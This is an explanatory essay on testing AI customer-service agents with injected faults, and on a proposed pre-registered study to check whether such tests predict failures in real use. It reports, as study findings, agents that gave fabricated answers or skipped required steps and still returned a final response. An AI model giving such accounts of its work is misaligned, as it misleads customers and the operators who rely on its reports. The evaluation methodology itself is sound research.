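The scoring rule can change a result as much as the choice of model does. In Gupta's main comparison, GPT-4.1 with neutral feedback produced the correct end state in all 32 clean runs that had a known result. Only 17 of those runs counted as full successes, because in the other 15 the model skipped required steps and gave an invalid final response. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, 37 percent of runs ended in an honest failure and 17 percent in a fabricated answer. An airline that accepts honest failures because staff can take over would count 83 percent of runs, rather than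 46 percent, as acceptable.

Results also depend on the harness. After a five-second rate limit, GPT-4o mini reached the correct end state in 11 of 24 runs with Gupta's basic policy and in all 24 with one automatic retry. Such choices can affect strong models too. In a separate experiment, recovery advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success by 7.9 points compared with a neutral reminder, and every loss occurred during a burst of server errors.

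Some faults are also easier to notice than others. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing was wrong. A test that uses mostly error messages will therefore make agents look better at noticing faults than one that uses mostly false values.

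### What software engineering learned about realistic faults

Long before AI agents existed, software engineers had to ask whether tests with injected faults predict failures in deployment. In their study of system calls, Zhang and colleagues choose errors that occur naturally. They also stress the importance of the surrounding conditions, which they consider practically impossible to reproduce in a test environment for a large system. For example, an airline can copy an error message exactly from its logs and still run the test with too few customers, an empty queue or a booking service that recovers too quickly.

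In their work on Java programs, Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that poor exception handling causes up to 92 percent of critical failures in conventional software. Injected errors exercise the code that handles exceptions, so they can expose weaknesses that matter in use. However, the figure does not show that an injected error causes the same loss as a natural one, and there is no comparable figure for agents.

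Even a close match between an injected fault and recorded incidents is evidence only that the condition occurs. Measuring how much loss it causes requires data on outcomes in deployment.

### A study that would settle the question

A validation study could cover ten companies, each running three versions of its customer-service agent. The versions should differ in model, prompt or harness, and all must meet the company's safety limits. If companies released only versions that beat their predecessors, the study would have the same problem as the Meituan data, where scores could not fall over time.

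1. Before release, each company records every version's clean score, its success in each condition, the expected shares and the weighted forecast. An outside party stores these with the analysis plan. Li and colleagues made their predictions before the experiments but did not fix their analysis plan in advance, so this study should do both.
2. The company assigns live requests to the three versions at random during the same weeks.
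3. Auditors check end states and messages for a random sample of all requests, as well as every reported incident. Complaints alone would miss customers who haven't noticed a wrong booking.
4. Two reviewers independently classify each incident and each sampled request by condition. They see neither the version's name nor the forecast, and one of the available labels is "not on the test list".
5. Analysts compare the forecasts with the results, using the recorded plan.

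Reviewers also need to classify successful requests, because a count of failures after timeouts means little without the total number of timeouts. They also need a strict rule for judging information false. He and colleagues require contrary evidence to come from an authoritative source and concern the same record and request. For the airline, a later reading of reservation R can disprove a success message only if nobody else has changed R in the meantime.

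Each claim then has its own test:

| Claim | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The condition occurs | Share of sampled requests that meet it | Close to the share recorded in advance |
| It causes failures | Failures with and without a fix, assigned at random | Fewer failures with the fix, only in that condition |
| The loss has the right size | Loss in use minus loss in the test | Interval within a margin chosen in advance |
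| The rankings match | Rank correlation between forecast and actual success | Interval above zero, and higher than for clean accuracy |

The randomised fix should address a harmless failure, such as needless handovers after unusual wording, because withholding a fix for double charges would harm customers. Suppose the test predicts that the fix will raise success from 85 to 90 percent in a condition that affects 20 percent of requests. With 10,000 requests in each group, about 2,000 per group would meet the condition. The difference in success between the groups would then have a margin of error of 2 points, small enough to distinguish the predicted 5-point gain from no gain.

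Measuring an agent's success rate under a fault takes far more traffic when the fault is rare. If a severe fault affects 2 percent of requests and the agent succeeds on 40 percent of those, measuring that success rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,300 affected requests, or 115,000 requests in total. A smaller study should report the severe fault separately with a wide interval rather than combine it with milder conditions.

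The ranking test is more precise with more versions. If forecasts and outcomes have a rank correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.02 to 0.88 with 12 versions and 0.30 to 0.79 with 30. These intervals assume that the versions are independent, but versions from one company share customers and tools. The analysts should therefore rank versions within each company and resample whole companies to get the interval.

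Clean accuracy, the ordinary benchmark score, is the baseline predictor. The analysts calculate its rank correlation with actual success in the same way, then compute an interval for the difference between this correlation and the one for the robustness tests. If that interval includes zero, the study has not shown that the robustness tests rank agents better than clean accuracy does. The tests could still be worth running if the randomised fixes prevented the failures the tests predicted.
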